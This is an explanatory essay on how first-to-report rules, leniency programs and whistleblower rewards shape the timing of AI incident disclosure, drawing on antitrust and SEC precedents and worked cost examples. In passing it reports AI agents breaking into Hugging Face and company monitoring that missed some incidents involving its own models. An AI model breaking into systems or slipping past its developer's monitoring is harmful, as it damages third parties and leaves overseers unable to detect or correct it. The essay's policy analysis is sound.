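# How first-to-report rules shape the timing of AI incident disclosure

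## What first-to-report rules are and how they change the decision to wait

A first-to-report rule makes the benefit of reporting a wrong or a failure depend on doing so before someone else does, or before the authority knows about it. The benefit may be immunity, a lower penalty or a payment. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. Many software companies pay only the first researcher who reports a particular security flaw. A teacher who promises to let off the first of three pupils to own up to a broken window is using the same kind of rule.

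The same question of timing comes up when an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm as an incident. An event that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss. A company may also discover a dangerous capability before anything has happened, for instance when a model in testing is found to be good at breaking into other people's computers. Somebody then has to decide whether to report it, to whom and how soon, and a first-to-report rule mostly affects the timing.

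### The parts of a rule

An originality requirement is a rule that a report must contain information the authority does not already have. For example, a police hotline with this requirement would pay a neighbor who names a burglar on Monday, but not another who names the same man on Thursday.

A safe harbor protects a party from specified liability if the party meets certain conditions, such as reporting in good faith by a deadline. In many US states, for example, someone who calls an ambulance for a friend who has overdosed is typically safe from a charge of drug possession, but not dealing.

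Self-report credit reduces or waives the penalty for a company that reports its own violation. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) mentions a workplace version, in which an employer is more lenient with staff who admit to pilfering than with staff it catches. Such credit is a first-to-report rule only if the company loses it once someone else reports the violation or the authority discovers it.

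A marker is a place in line that an authority gives a reporter in return for a short first notice, and holds while the reporter investigates and completes the report. It works like the number a patient takes at a walk-in clinic before filling in the forms.

A discovery trigger is the event that starts a reporting deadline. A home insurer may want notice of water damage within thirty days, and the deadline depends on whether that period starts when the owner notices a damp patch or when a plumber finds the burst pipe. For an AI company, the period could similarly start when an engineer sees something odd in the logs or when the company judges it serious.

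### Who reports, and to whom

Five kinds of people or organizations might report an AI incident. The developer trained the model. The deployer runs it in a product or in its own business. An insider is an employee, contractor or adviser who knows of the incident through work for the company. The victim suffered the harm. An outside evaluator tests or studies models from outside the company that makes them.

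Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered along the supply chain. They cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reports were the most frequent source of new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. The developer may not be the first to know about an incident. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI recognized the AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

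A company can report an incident to the authority, to affected parties so they can protect themselves, or to the public. It can tell one without telling the others, and the downsides of each differ. On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic publicly announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It shared details of the unfixed flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

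Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses that episode to introduce a model of why a laboratory might keep quiet about verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders act, but it also lets a rival infer that the laboratory is probably ahead, because dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects. The rival may then speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from that, and in the model they withhold warnings more often than others. Paying laboratories to warn produces more warnings, but over a range of payments it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one reduces the rival's reaction to each public warning.

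This is theory, and Ding grants that the public record cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Still, it gives a reason to distinguish reports to an authority from public announcements. A confidential notice to an authority may harm a company much less than a press release about the same facts, and a rule that rewards only the press release will get fewer reports from the companies with the most advanced models.

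### The waiting condition

Suppose a company has just learned of an incident and is not yet required to report it. It can report today, or wait and decide again in a week. Whether waiting is better depends on five quantities, with all costs measured in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

- F is the cost to the company if someone else reports first. It includes the full penalty, lawsuits, and the damage to the company's name from having kept quiet.
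- R is the cost of reporting: whatever penalty remains after any credit, plus bad publicity, legal exposure and any help the report gives to rivals.
- h is the chance in any one week that someone else reports first. An inspector who finds the incident unaided counts as someone else.
- g is the chance in any one week that the matter becomes moot, so that the company never pays for it. The period for bringing a claim might run out, or the last evidence might disappear in a routine deletion of logs.
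- b is the value of investigating for another week before reporting. The alarm may turn out to be false, or the company may be able to send a narrower and more accurate notice.

Reporting now costs R. If the company waits a week, there is a chance h that someone else gets there first, and it pays F. There is a chance g that the matter goes away, and it pays nothing. Otherwise, with chance 1 − h − g, nothing has changed and the company reports one week later at cost R. In the meantime it has gained b. The expected cost of "one week later" is therefore

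hF + (1 − h − g)R − b.

"Now" is cheaper when R is smaller than this sum. Taking R from both sides and moving the negative terms across gives the waiting condition:

h(F − R) > gR + b.

The left side is the expected loss from waiting a week, which is the extra loss from coming second multiplied by the chance of coming second. The right side is the possible gain from waiting, which is the chance of never incurring R plus the value of knowing more.

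Suppose F = 100, g = 0.01 and b = 1, which are illustrative numbers and not from a real case. If reporting costs 70, the right side is 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 and the left side is 30h, so the company reports only if h exceeds about 5.7% a week. If reporting costs 40, the right side is 1.4 and the left side is 60h, so the threshold drops to about 2.3%. A weekly chance of 5.7% means slightly better than even odds that someone else will report within three months, while 2.3% means about a one in four chance. Lowering R reduces the threshold both by widening the gap between F and R and by leaving the company less to gain from the matter going away.

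Raising F from 100 to 130, with R still at 70, also lowers the threshold, to about 2.8%. A marker lowers b, because the company can send a short notice, keep its place and investigate afterwards. If that reduces b to zero, the threshold at R = 70 falls to 2.3%, the same as if the cost of reporting had been cut to 40.

With fixed numbers the condition yields only two kinds of company, those that report at once and those that never do: if waiting a week is cheaper today, it will be cheaper next week as well. Delay in between comes from numbers that move. Suppose h is 4% and R is 70. The left side is 1.2, below the 1.7 on the right, and the company waits. After a month it knows most of what it is going to know, and another week of investigation is worth only 0.2. The right side is now 0.9, and it reports. A call from a journalist would have the same effect through h. (The one-week comparison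 can mislead when h is about to fall. A company that expects the danger to pass by Friday may prefer to sit out a bad week even though the condition, read on Monday, favors reporting.)

Part of b is the value of learning more about h before deciding whether to report. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* (Feess and Walzl, 2006) models offenders who learn privately, after the offense, how likely the authorities are to catch them. An AI company in the first days after an incident is in much the same position because it does not yet know whether the victim has noticed or how many of its staff have seen the logs.

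### The theory behind it

The basic logic comes from Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a violator who reports pays a sanction r for certain. One who stays silent is examined with probability p and pays a sanction s if the examiners find the violation. The violator reports only if r is no greater than ps. If a company never reports, the chance that someone else reports before the matter becomes moot is h/(h + g). With b at zero, the waiting condition becomes R < F × h/(h + g), which is Kaplow and Shavell's comparison with h/(h + g) in place of p.

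At h = 3% and g = 1%, that chance is three in four, so silence costs the company an expected 75. With b back at 1, the company gains 1 for each week of silence and can expect 25 weeks before the matter ends either way, which reduces the net cost of silence to 50. It will therefore report if reporting costs 40 but not if it costs 70.

Kaplow and Shavell would set the sanction for people who report themselves (r) equal to the expected sanction for those who don't (ps), or slightly below it. People deciding whether to commit the harmful act then face the same expected sanction as before, so the discount does not weaken deterrence, but those who go ahead now report it. The authority saves the expense of looking for them, and people who dislike risk get a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. The less evidence the authority has, the larger the discount should be. With a sanction of 100,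 someone who has a 20% chance of punishment needs a discount of 80 to come forward, while someone with a 90% chance needs only 10. An originality requirement is a crude version of this scale, since it gives full credit for reports made before the authority knows and none for those made after. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small, even where the chance of punishment was well below one.

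Their authority, however, controls the whole of r, while an AI regulator controls only the part of R that is its own penalty. If 45 of the 70 in the worked example comes from publicity, private lawsuits and help to rivals, waiving the entire fine lowers R to 45 and the threshold to about 2.6% a week. The regulator can lower them further only by changing who may see the report or what others may do with it.

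In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the violator decides once. Marinovic and Varas's *No news is good news* (2016) comes closer to the waiting condition because it lets a manager decide over time. The manager knows that the firm's value has fallen, but the market may learn this from an outside source at any moment. If that happens before the manager discloses the news, the manager faces a penalty for withholding it. Hiding the news therefore has an ongoing cost equal to the rate at which outside news arrives multiplied by the expected penalty, which is the counterpart of hF. One of their examples is the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. They trace its 2012 settlement with the US government to four employees who had told the government that the company was concealing two internal studies of its diabetes drug Avandia.

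Bad news from other companies can also prompt a waiting company to disclose. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) tries to explain why bad corporate announcements tend to cluster while good ones do not. In the model, investors cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or has nothing to report, so a firm with bad news can keep its share price up for a while by staying silent. In a shorter summary under the same title, Acharya compares this choice to holding an option. A firm cannot take back a disclosure, so if it discloses early, it gives up the chance that good news about the wider market will lift its price further than its own news would have. Firms therefore wait, sometimes disclosing nothing at all until an expected piece of public news arrives. If that news is bad enough, investors mark down the silent firms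 too. Information that would have lowered a firm's price earlier is now better than what investors assume, so the firm releases it at once.

For AI developers, this means that R depends on what outsiders already believe. When one developer admits to a serious incident, customers and regulators start to wonder about the others, and a company withholding a milder incident loses less by disclosing it. The same admission probably raises h, as journalists and evaluators start checking the other developers. Acharya and colleagues built their model to study share prices, and it includes no penalty for letting someone else disclose first. But it does suggest that a burst of disclosures is weak evidence of a burst of incidents, because some developers may have been waiting for others to disclose.

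### The incentive not to look

The waiting condition starts on the day the company finds out, and the company partly controls whether it finds out at all. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) addresses the complaint that firms check their own compliance with environmental rules too little because they fear that what they find will be used against them. Firms need separate incentives to test for problems and to fix the ones they find, and the usual remedies do not get both right.

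The earlier numbers show how credit for reporting can fail to encourage a company to look for incidents. With h still at 3% and g at 1%, suppose an AI company has an incident it does not know about. If someone else reports it, the company can plead honest ignorance and pay 40, instead of the 100 it would pay if it had known. If it does not look, it has a three-in-four chance of paying 40, an expected cost of 30. If it looks and finds the incident, its best choice when R = 40 is to report, which costs 40. So it does better not to look, although it would report promptly if it knew. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated. In this example, searching would be the better choice only if a company that had not searched faced a cost of more than about 53, instead of 40, when someone else reported the incident. This calculation leaves out the expense of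 searching and the best reason to search, which is to stop the fault from happening again.

A discovery trigger can make matters worse. If the deadline runs from the moment a company judges an incident serious, the company can delay that judgment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 work on AI insurance, describes a related habit of burying forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It bases this on cyber insurance, where lawyers trying to limit liability can crowd out the engineers who would have shared the lessons. It forecasts the same pattern for AI.

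Companies also miss incidents they are looking for. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Anthropic's first scan for incidents involving its own models missed one of four, and its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use. A dataset from Transluce, an outside evaluator, moved the earliest known activity by AI agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Even a very generous reward for prompt reporting will therefore bring in only what the company's own monitoring catches, and outside evaluators can find incidents for which the developer never faced the decision to wait. None of this shows that anyone deliberately ignored incidents.

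### Many guilty parties or one

First-to-report rules became known through their use against cartels, where each member knows that the others could confess at any time. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, analyze shorter-lived group offenses, such as insider trading, under a policy that reduces each wrongdoer's penalty according to the order in which they report. One member's report makes the authority more likely to catch those who stay silent. If the reductions are small, it is stable for everyone to report and also for no one to report, and which outcome occurs depends on how much the members trust each other. If the reductions are large enough, reporting is the better choice whatever the others do, so all of them race to report.

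The US insider-trading case against Christopher Saridakis, an executive at the e-commerce firm GSI Commerce, shows how much cooperation can reduce a penalty. One co-conspirator cooperated early and paid no penalty. A second helped the prosecution and paid a penalty equal to half his profits. A third gave up his profits and paid a penalty of at least three times that amount.

Immunity also does less harm when there are several culprits. The first to confess goes free, but the confession helps convict the rest. This raises the expected penalty for joining the scheme, and in Landeo and Spier's model the policy strengthens deterrence. With a single wrongdoer there is no one else to convict, so in Kaplow and Shavell's model deterrence stays intact only if r, the penalty for those who report, is close to ps, the expected penalty for those who don't. If r is well below ps, people have less reason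 to avoid the harmful act. A regulator that promises full immunity to an AI developer for reporting its own failures may get more reports and, at the margin, less care. There is a similar conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies to account, because the threat of fines deters voluntary reports. Few reporting systems serve both purposes, so Wei and Heim suggest running separate ones.

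Guilty parties may not race to report, even when there are several of them. *Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) reviewed sixteen years of European Commission decisions and found that cartel members often applied for leniency long after the cartel had collapsed, even though each had at least one rival for first place who knew everything that mattered.

An AI incident often has one responsible company, with no accomplice who could confess first, so h comes from insiders, victims, outside evaluators and the authority's own inspectors. But when a developer's model fails inside a deployer's product, both may be at fault and each holds part of the evidence, which is closer to the cartel case. With only one company, h is roughly the sum of each source's chance of reporting. Suppose an insider, a victim and an evaluator each have a 2% chance of reporting in a given week, independently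 of one another. Together they bring h to about 5.9%, just over the threshold for a company whose cost of reporting is 70. With only two of them, h is about 4%, and the company waits.

Those chances depend on what the people behind them stand to gain. Marinovic and Varas extend their model with a whistleblower who can investigate the firm at a cost and collects a reward for proving that it hid bad news. In that version, some concealment always remains, however large the penalty. If firms never hid anything, the whistleblower would find nothing and stop investigating, and hiding would then be safe again.

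## Antitrust: immunity for the first cartel member to confess

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice prosecutes companies that fix prices, rig bids or divide customers among themselves. Since 1978 it has offered leniency to companies that confess, but for the first fifteen years it received only about one application a year, and none led it to an international or large domestic cartel. Prosecutors could refuse leniency to a company that had already confessed, so companies could not know in advance what they would get for confessing.

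In August 1993 the Division rewrote the policy. Leniency became automatic for a qualifying company if the Division had not heard about the cartel from anyone else. A company could sometimes still qualify after an investigation had started, and its cooperating employees could share its protection. Other authorities adopted similar programs. In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo describes a "leniency revolution" in which confessions replaced buyers' complaints, audits and raids as the normal way to find a cartel.

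### From the marker call to the final letter

Suppose a lawyer at a pipe manufacturer finds emails in which the sales staff agreed prices with a competitor. The current procedure is in the Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, the part of its manual for prosecutors that covers criminal antitrust cases. (The department adopted a uniform self-disclosure policy for its other prosecutors in March 2026 but left the antitrust policy separate, according to Sidley's *U.S. DOJ Implements Uniform Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework* (2026).)

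The lawyer first asks the Division for a marker. At this stage the company needs only some evidence that it broke the law. It has to describe the general nature of the conduct, identify the product precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available, and give its own name. Earlier guidance allowed anonymous markers, but the Division appears to have dropped them in 2022, as the legal publisher JD Supra noted. While the pipe manufacturer holds its marker, no other member of the same conspiracy can get one.

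The company then investigates, and once it has handed over enough information, the Division sends it a conditional leniency letter. To receive the final letter, the company must keep cooperating, confess as a company rather than only through individual managers, try to compensate the victims and improve its compliance program. The Division normally sends that letter only after it has finished prosecuting everyone else, which can take years.

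The leniency available to a company depends on what the Division knew when the company reported. Type A leniency requires the company to report before an investigation has begun and before the Division has received information about the cartel from any other source, so a single tip from a customer can rule it out. Type B leniency is still possible after that, as long as the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict the applicant. The applicant must be the first to qualify, and the Division must decide that leniency would not be unfair to the others, considering the applicant's role, its criminal record and how late it applied.

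Under Type A, current directors, officers and employees who cooperate fully also avoid criminal charges, while under Type B the Division decides whether to protect them. An executive who might go to prison therefore has a personal reason to want the company to report early, in addition to what the company would save.

The second company to call gets no leniency. It can plead guilty, cooperate and hope for a smaller fine, but it will probably be convicted and some of its executives may be prosecuted. Its best option may be to report a different cartel that the Division does not know about. Under "leniency plus", this can earn the company leniency for the newly reported cartel and a further discount on its fine for the first.

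The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* announced a further change in April 2022. To qualify, a company must now report promptly after discovering the illegal activity, even if nobody else is close to reporting. Discovery counts from the day the company's board or lawyers first learn of the conduct, so any earlier years in which sales staff ran the cartel do not count against the company. The company may take some time to check that the allegation is true, but it has to show that it reported promptly.

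The rule gives a company more reason to confess on the first day, but it may have the opposite effect later. A company that sat on the emails for a year has probably lost its chance of leniency, and with it most of its reason to confess. The rule also gives sales managers another reason to keep the lawyers from finding out. The net effect depends on how many companies have just begun to delay and how many have already waited a long time, which the Division cannot observe.

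Customers can still sue a cartel member that has immunity from prosecution. In the United States they can claim three times what the cartel overcharged them, and each member can be liable for the harm done by all of them. If the pipe manufacturer overcharged its customers by $10 million and its competitors overcharged theirs by $30 million, it could face claims of up to $120 million. In 2004, Congress limited this liability for successful leniency applicants that also help the plaintiffs. They now owe only the actual damages on their own sales, which would be $10 million for the pipe manufacturer.

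### The European scale

The European Commission has run its own leniency program since 1996. A 2006 notice still sets out the rules, according to the Commission's *Leniency*, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022) explains how the Commission applies them. Full immunity goes to the first company whose evidence lets the Commission carry out a targeted inspection or establish the infringement.

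The European Commission's program differs from the American one mainly in its scale of discounts for companies that come forward after the first. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, the next company to add significant value to the Commission's evidence gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the one after that gets 20% to 30%, and any others get up to 20%. If each company would otherwise pay €100 million, the first pays nothing, the second €50 million to €70 million, the third €70 million to €80 million and a fourth at least €80 million. The Commission also grants markers, usually in return for brief details of the cartel. It can fine companies but cannot imprison anyone, so European executives have less personally at stake in confessing first than American ones.

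### Two firms deciding at once

Suppose two firms ran a cartel, and each must decide whether to report without knowing what the other is doing. A firm that stays silent while the other reports pays 100. If neither reports, there is a one-in-five chance that the authority finds the cartel unaided, so each firm's expected cost is 20. A firm that reports alone still pays 30 for things leniency cannot remove, such as damages and legal fees. If both report, each is equally likely to be first. The first pays 30 and the second, with some credit for cooperating, pays 80, so each firm's expected cost is 55, which is 25 more than if it alone had reported.

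| Cost to one firm | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20 | 100 |
| Report | 30 | 55 |

Let q be the chance that the other firm reports. Silence has an expected cost of 100q + 20(1 − q), which is 20 + 80q. Reporting has an expected cost of 30 + 25q. Reporting is cheaper when 55q is more than 10, which means q is above about 18%.

There are two stable outcomes, in which neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. If each firm is sure that the other will stay silent, silence costs 20 and reporting costs 30, so both stay silent. If each is sure that the other will report, silence costs 100 and reporting costs 55, so both race to the authority. Both firms would prefer mutual silence to the race, but a firm is better off reporting if it sees even a one-in-five chance that the other will report.

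Higher fines make silence harder to sustain but don't rule it out. If the silent firm paid 150 instead of 100 when the other reported, the threshold would fall below 10%, but two firms that trusted each other completely would still keep quiet. To prevent that, the authority has to change the left-hand column of the table, either by bringing the cost of reporting alone below 20 or by finding enough cartels on its own to push the expected cost of mutual silence above 30.

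Harrington (2013), in *Corporate Leniency Programs when Firms Have Private Information*, adds that the firms may disagree about how likely the authority is to catch them, because each has private information, perhaps from a nervous customer or an inspector's odd question. A firm may apply for leniency because it expects a conviction, or because it fears that the other firm expects one and will apply first. Harrington calls the second motive pre-emption.

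Suppose a firm with worrying information puts the expected cost of mutual silence at 40, and one with reassuring information puts it at 10. The worried firm reports whatever the other does, because reporting costs it 30 rather than 40 if the other stays silent, and 55 rather than 100 if the other reports. The calm firm should report only if it thinks the chance that the other will report is above about 31%. If it sees an even chance that the other firm is worried, it should therefore report, even though it expects the authority to find nothing. If it puts that chance at only 20%, it can stay silent. An authority can therefore get more confessions by making each firm less sure what the other has heard.

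A developer and a deployer involved in the same AI failure could be in a similar position, each with its own idea of how much the regulator knows and how worried the other company is.

The credit for coming second makes firms more willing to report but gives them less reason to hurry. If the loser of the race paid the full 100, the threshold in the original example would rise from 18% to 22%, because reporting would be a worse gamble. If the loser paid only 30, like the winner, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. But a firm that could still pay only 30 after the other had confessed would have no reason to hurry, and could keep quiet until it had to report. The Commission's discounts for later applicants may partly explain the long delays that Gärtner and Zhou found among European cartel members, although their results do not isolate that cause.

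Landeo and Spier's discounts address this trade-off by reducing the penalty for wrongdoers who report, with larger reductions for those who report earlier. In the 2020 version of their paper, well-chosen discounts can achieve the right amount of deterrence at no enforcement cost if the harm from the offense is not too great, because the wrongdoers supply the evidence themselves. For more harmful offenses, the authority still has to spend money on catching people.

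### What happened after 1993

Nobody knows how many cartels there are, which makes leniency hard to evaluate. If an authority finds more cartels after a reform, it may be getting better at finding them, or there may be more to find. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem by examining how the number of discoveries changed over time, using all the Antitrust Division's indictments and information reports (its formal charges) from 1985 to 2005.

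Suppose there are 100 cartels, ten new ones form each year, and the authority catches 10% of them annually, so discoveries hold steady at ten a year. If a leniency program then raises the catch rate to 16% and cuts new cartels to four a year, discoveries jump to 16 in the first year because the old cartels are still there to be caught. As the pool shrinks, discoveries eventually settle at four a year. The early jump indicates better detection, and the later fall below the original level indicates deterrence.

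Miller's estimates from US data imply that the reform raised the rate of detection by about 60% and reduced the formation of new cartels by about the same proportion. This is good evidence for a policy of this kind, but it comes from one country and one reform. The Division also began pursuing international cartels and asking for much larger fines in the 1990s, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of those changes with the effects of leniency.

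Evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Brenner, in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009), used data from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the Commission's 1996 program made collusion harder. That program left companies less certain of immunity than its 2002 successor, so the difference from Miller's results may reflect predictability more than leniency in general. The European result resembles the Division's own experience before 1993.

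Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of undetected cartels because the experimenter sees every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and colleagues (2012) had participants act as competing firms that set prices repeatedly. Participants could discuss prices, which made them a cartel and exposed them to fines, and they could report the cartel.

In an experiment, fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices that cartels charged, because players used reports to punish partners who undercut them. Leniency deterred more cartels, but the ones that still formed were more stable. When the experimenters paid players who reported, prices fell to the competitive level.

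In a second experiment, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), the same team varied the size of the fine and the chance that the authority would find a cartel unaided. With leniency and a high fine, deterrence was strong even when that chance was zero. The players mainly feared being reported by each other, which fits the two-firm example. But laboratory players have no lawyers and face no customer lawsuits, so the experiments probably overstate how well the policy works.

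Most of the theory also assumes that the authority keeps looking for cartels as hard as before. But a successful leniency program could gradually weaken the threat of detection it depends on, because staff who are busy with confessions may start fewer investigations of their own. Fewer investigations would lower the expected cost of mutual silence. In the two-firm example, halving that cost from 20 to 10 raises the threshold from 18% to 31%.

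### Paying employees to get there first

In 2025 the Division and the US Postal Service began offering rewards to whistleblowers who report antitrust crimes. A whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of the money collected if the information is original and leads to a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million.

The first award came on January 29, 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, a whistleblower received $1 million, about 30% of the $3.28 million fine that the used-car auction company EBLOCK had agreed to pay. EBLOCK bought another auction platform in November 2020 and did not act immediately to stop bid-rigging there, which continued until February 2022.

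King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by a former official who helped launch the program, explains that the originality requirement applies to each piece of information. Type A leniency, by contrast, is available only if the Division did not already know about the cartel. An employee who explains the code words in an email nine months into an investigation can still earn a reward. Several whistleblowers can share up to 30% of one fine, so others still have a reason to come forward after the first report.

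An employee becomes ineligible for a reward after receiving an individual subpoena, and probably also once the employer has a marker. The company's cooperation then covers its staff, and what they tell the Division is no longer voluntary. The marker that protects the company's place in line therefore probably also removes its employees' financial reason to report.

The company can easily lose that race. If an employee complains internally and then goes to the Division within 120 days, the report counts from the date of the complaint. The company's own duty to report promptly also starts if the complaint reaches its lawyers. An employee who took part in the cartel can get leniency instead of the company, because the Division gives it to only one organization or individual per conspiracy. An individual can qualify only while the Division knows nothing about the conspiracy.

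In the two-firm example, an employee's report affects the firms in the same way as discovery by the authority. If rewards raised the chance of exposure from one in five to one in three, the expected cost of mutual silence would rise from 20 to 33, which is more than the cost of 30 for reporting alone. Each firm would then do better to report, regardless of what the other did.

There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes a Division official who described a "frenzy" of new reports in the program's first months. But the official was promoting the program, and more tips from employees would not alone show that companies are confessing sooner.

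### Why applications fell

Leniency applications had been falling while the Division was adding rewards. In *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported that applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2021 across the authorities it surveys. The trend was already being debated in the competition-law magazine CPI Chronicle in 2019. In *The European Commission pleads for leniency, but does it convince potential applicants?*, the law firm Linklaters describes fewer immunity applications in Europe and doubts that the Commission's 2022 guidance will bring many back.

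Allen & Overy's *General downturn in immunity and leniency cases continues* counted 31 leniency cases decided in 2020, 32 in 2021 and 18 in 2022. Most of the 2022 drop was in the Americas. Cases take years to decide, so these figures partly reflect how many companies came forward in the 2010s.

Allen & Overy attributes much of the decline to the cost and uncertainty of applying, including private damages suits and liability in other countries. This explanation is plausible in theory, though lawsuits also make it more expensive to be caught. Suppose lawsuits add 10 to the costs of every firm in an exposed cartel. In the two-firm example, the cost of reporting alone rises from 30 to 40, and the cost of staying silent while the other firm reports rises from 100 to 110. The cost of mutual silence rises only from 20 to 22, because the cartel will probably never be discovered. As a result, the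 threshold rises from 18% to 29%.

A 2014 European directive made it easier for victims of cartels to sue, and member states had until the end of 2016 to put it into law. Leniency applications fell over the same period, which is consistent with the risk of lawsuits discouraging firms from confessing. The directive gives immunity recipients some protection from claims by other cartel members' customers, but they still have to compensate their own.

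This explanation fits the United States much less well. Customers there could already sue for triple damages when applications rose sharply after 1993, and Congress made those suits less costly for successful applicants in 2004, well before the recent fall. Even in Europe, a senior Commission official reported in January 2023 that applications were not following the worldwide decline, although the directive was still in force. Damages suits probably discouraged some European companies from confessing, but they cannot fully explain the decline.

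Weaker enforcement may also partly explain why fewer companies are coming forward. JD Supra described several years of falling US fines alongside the drop, and lower fines leave a silent company with less to lose. It's also possible that leniency worked and fewer cartels are left to confess to, as in the later years of Miller's pattern. The number of applications can't show whether this happened. It would help to know how many investigations authorities start without a confession, because if there are fewer cartels, the same search effort should also uncover fewer.

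### Letting the worst offender go

The first cartel member to confess may also be the guiltiest, because a company that organized the scheme has the best records and may have the best lawyers. The US policy therefore excludes any company that coerced others into joining or was clearly the leader or originator. The European Commission denies immunity only to companies that coerced others, and they can still get a reduced fine.

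A broad exclusion of cartel leaders from leniency could also discourage other members from confessing. In the two-firm example, if one firm led the cartel and cannot get leniency, it has little reason to confess. The other firm knows that the chance of the leader reporting is close to zero, so it is better off staying silent, which costs it 20 instead of 30. The exclusion therefore makes both firms less likely to be reported, including the leader it was meant to punish. The problem is smaller in a cartel of six, where the other five can still race each other to confess. The Division interprets its exclusion narrowly, and if two companies led the cartel together, both can remain eligible.

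The successful applicant still has to compensate its victims. If Miller is right, the prospect of such confessions also keeps some cartels from forming.

The whistleblower program strengthens the objection. King & Spalding notes that an employee who took part in a cartel can seek both individual leniency and a reward, and so might avoid prosecution and be paid out of the employer's fine. Individual leniency also excludes leaders and coercers, but a junior salesperson who followed the boss's instructions could still qualify, and may be the person most likely to have kept the relevant emails.

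## Securities and corporate crime: the race between employee and company

The antitrust rewards that began in 2025 resemble an older and much larger program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock and bond markets. Congress created the program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to pay people who report violations of securities law, such as a company lying to its investors. A company with false accounts often has no accomplice that could confess first, but its employees can earn money by reporting a violation that the company could earn credit for reporting itself.

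### What the SEC pays for

The SEC pays a whistleblower whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, and several whistleblowers in the same case share that sum.

The information has to be original. Under the federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*), it must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, the SEC must not already have it from someone else, and it can't come entirely from a news story, a court hearing or a government report. A bookkeeper who has seen a second set of accounts would qualify. An outsider who works out from public shipping records that a company cannot have sold as much as it claims might also qualify, if the analysis reveals something not generally known.

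As in the antitrust program, a whistleblower can still earn an award after a case has opened, but only if they add materially to what the SEC has and report before investigators ask them about the subject.

Compliance staff, outside auditors, and directors who hear about misconduct from others generally can't claim an SEC award for what they learn through those roles until 120 days after they tell the company's audit committee, its chief legal or compliance officer, or their own supervisor. They can qualify sooner if they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The company therefore usually has a four-month head start over these insiders in reporting to the SEC.

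For other employees, the 120 days have the opposite effect, as they do in the antitrust program. An employee who complains internally and then sends the same information to the SEC within that period keeps the date of the internal complaint, and so stays ahead of a colleague who goes straight to the SEC in the meantime. The internal complaint works much like a marker, except that the employee makes it to the company instead of the authority.

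The employee can also get credit for what the company finds. Suppose a junior accountant reports one false invoice to the company, which investigates, finds forty more and gives them all to the SEC. When it adopted the rules, the SEC (2011) explained that it credits the whistleblower with everything the company provides. The accountant's award could reflect all 41 invoices, provided the accountant also reported to the SEC within 120 days of telling the company. Taking part in the company's internal reporting system can also raise the award percentage.

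Paying awards as a share of sanctions could tempt an employee to let a fraud grow. If sanctions would be $10 million today and $16 million in a year, an employee who expects 20% gains $1.2 million by waiting, as long as nobody else reports. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award* lists the factors it considers, including whether the employee knew the facts but did nothing, whether the employee came forward only after hearing of an investigation, and whether there was a good reason to wait. If the SEC cut the percentage to 12%, the employee who waited would receive $1.92 million, less than the $2 million from reporting today.

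The SEC must award at least 10% in total, which limits the penalty for delay. A sole whistleblower who would have received 30% of $10 million by reporting earlier still receives more from 10% of $40 million. The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers who delay can also lose the presumption that they will receive the full 30%, which applies when the largest possible award is $5 million or less.

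### Why employees may go outside first

The award rules give employees little financial reason to bypass their employer. The SEC argued in its *Verfuerth v. Orion Energy* court filing (2017) that it had designed them with this in mind. Retaliation law gives employees a different incentive.

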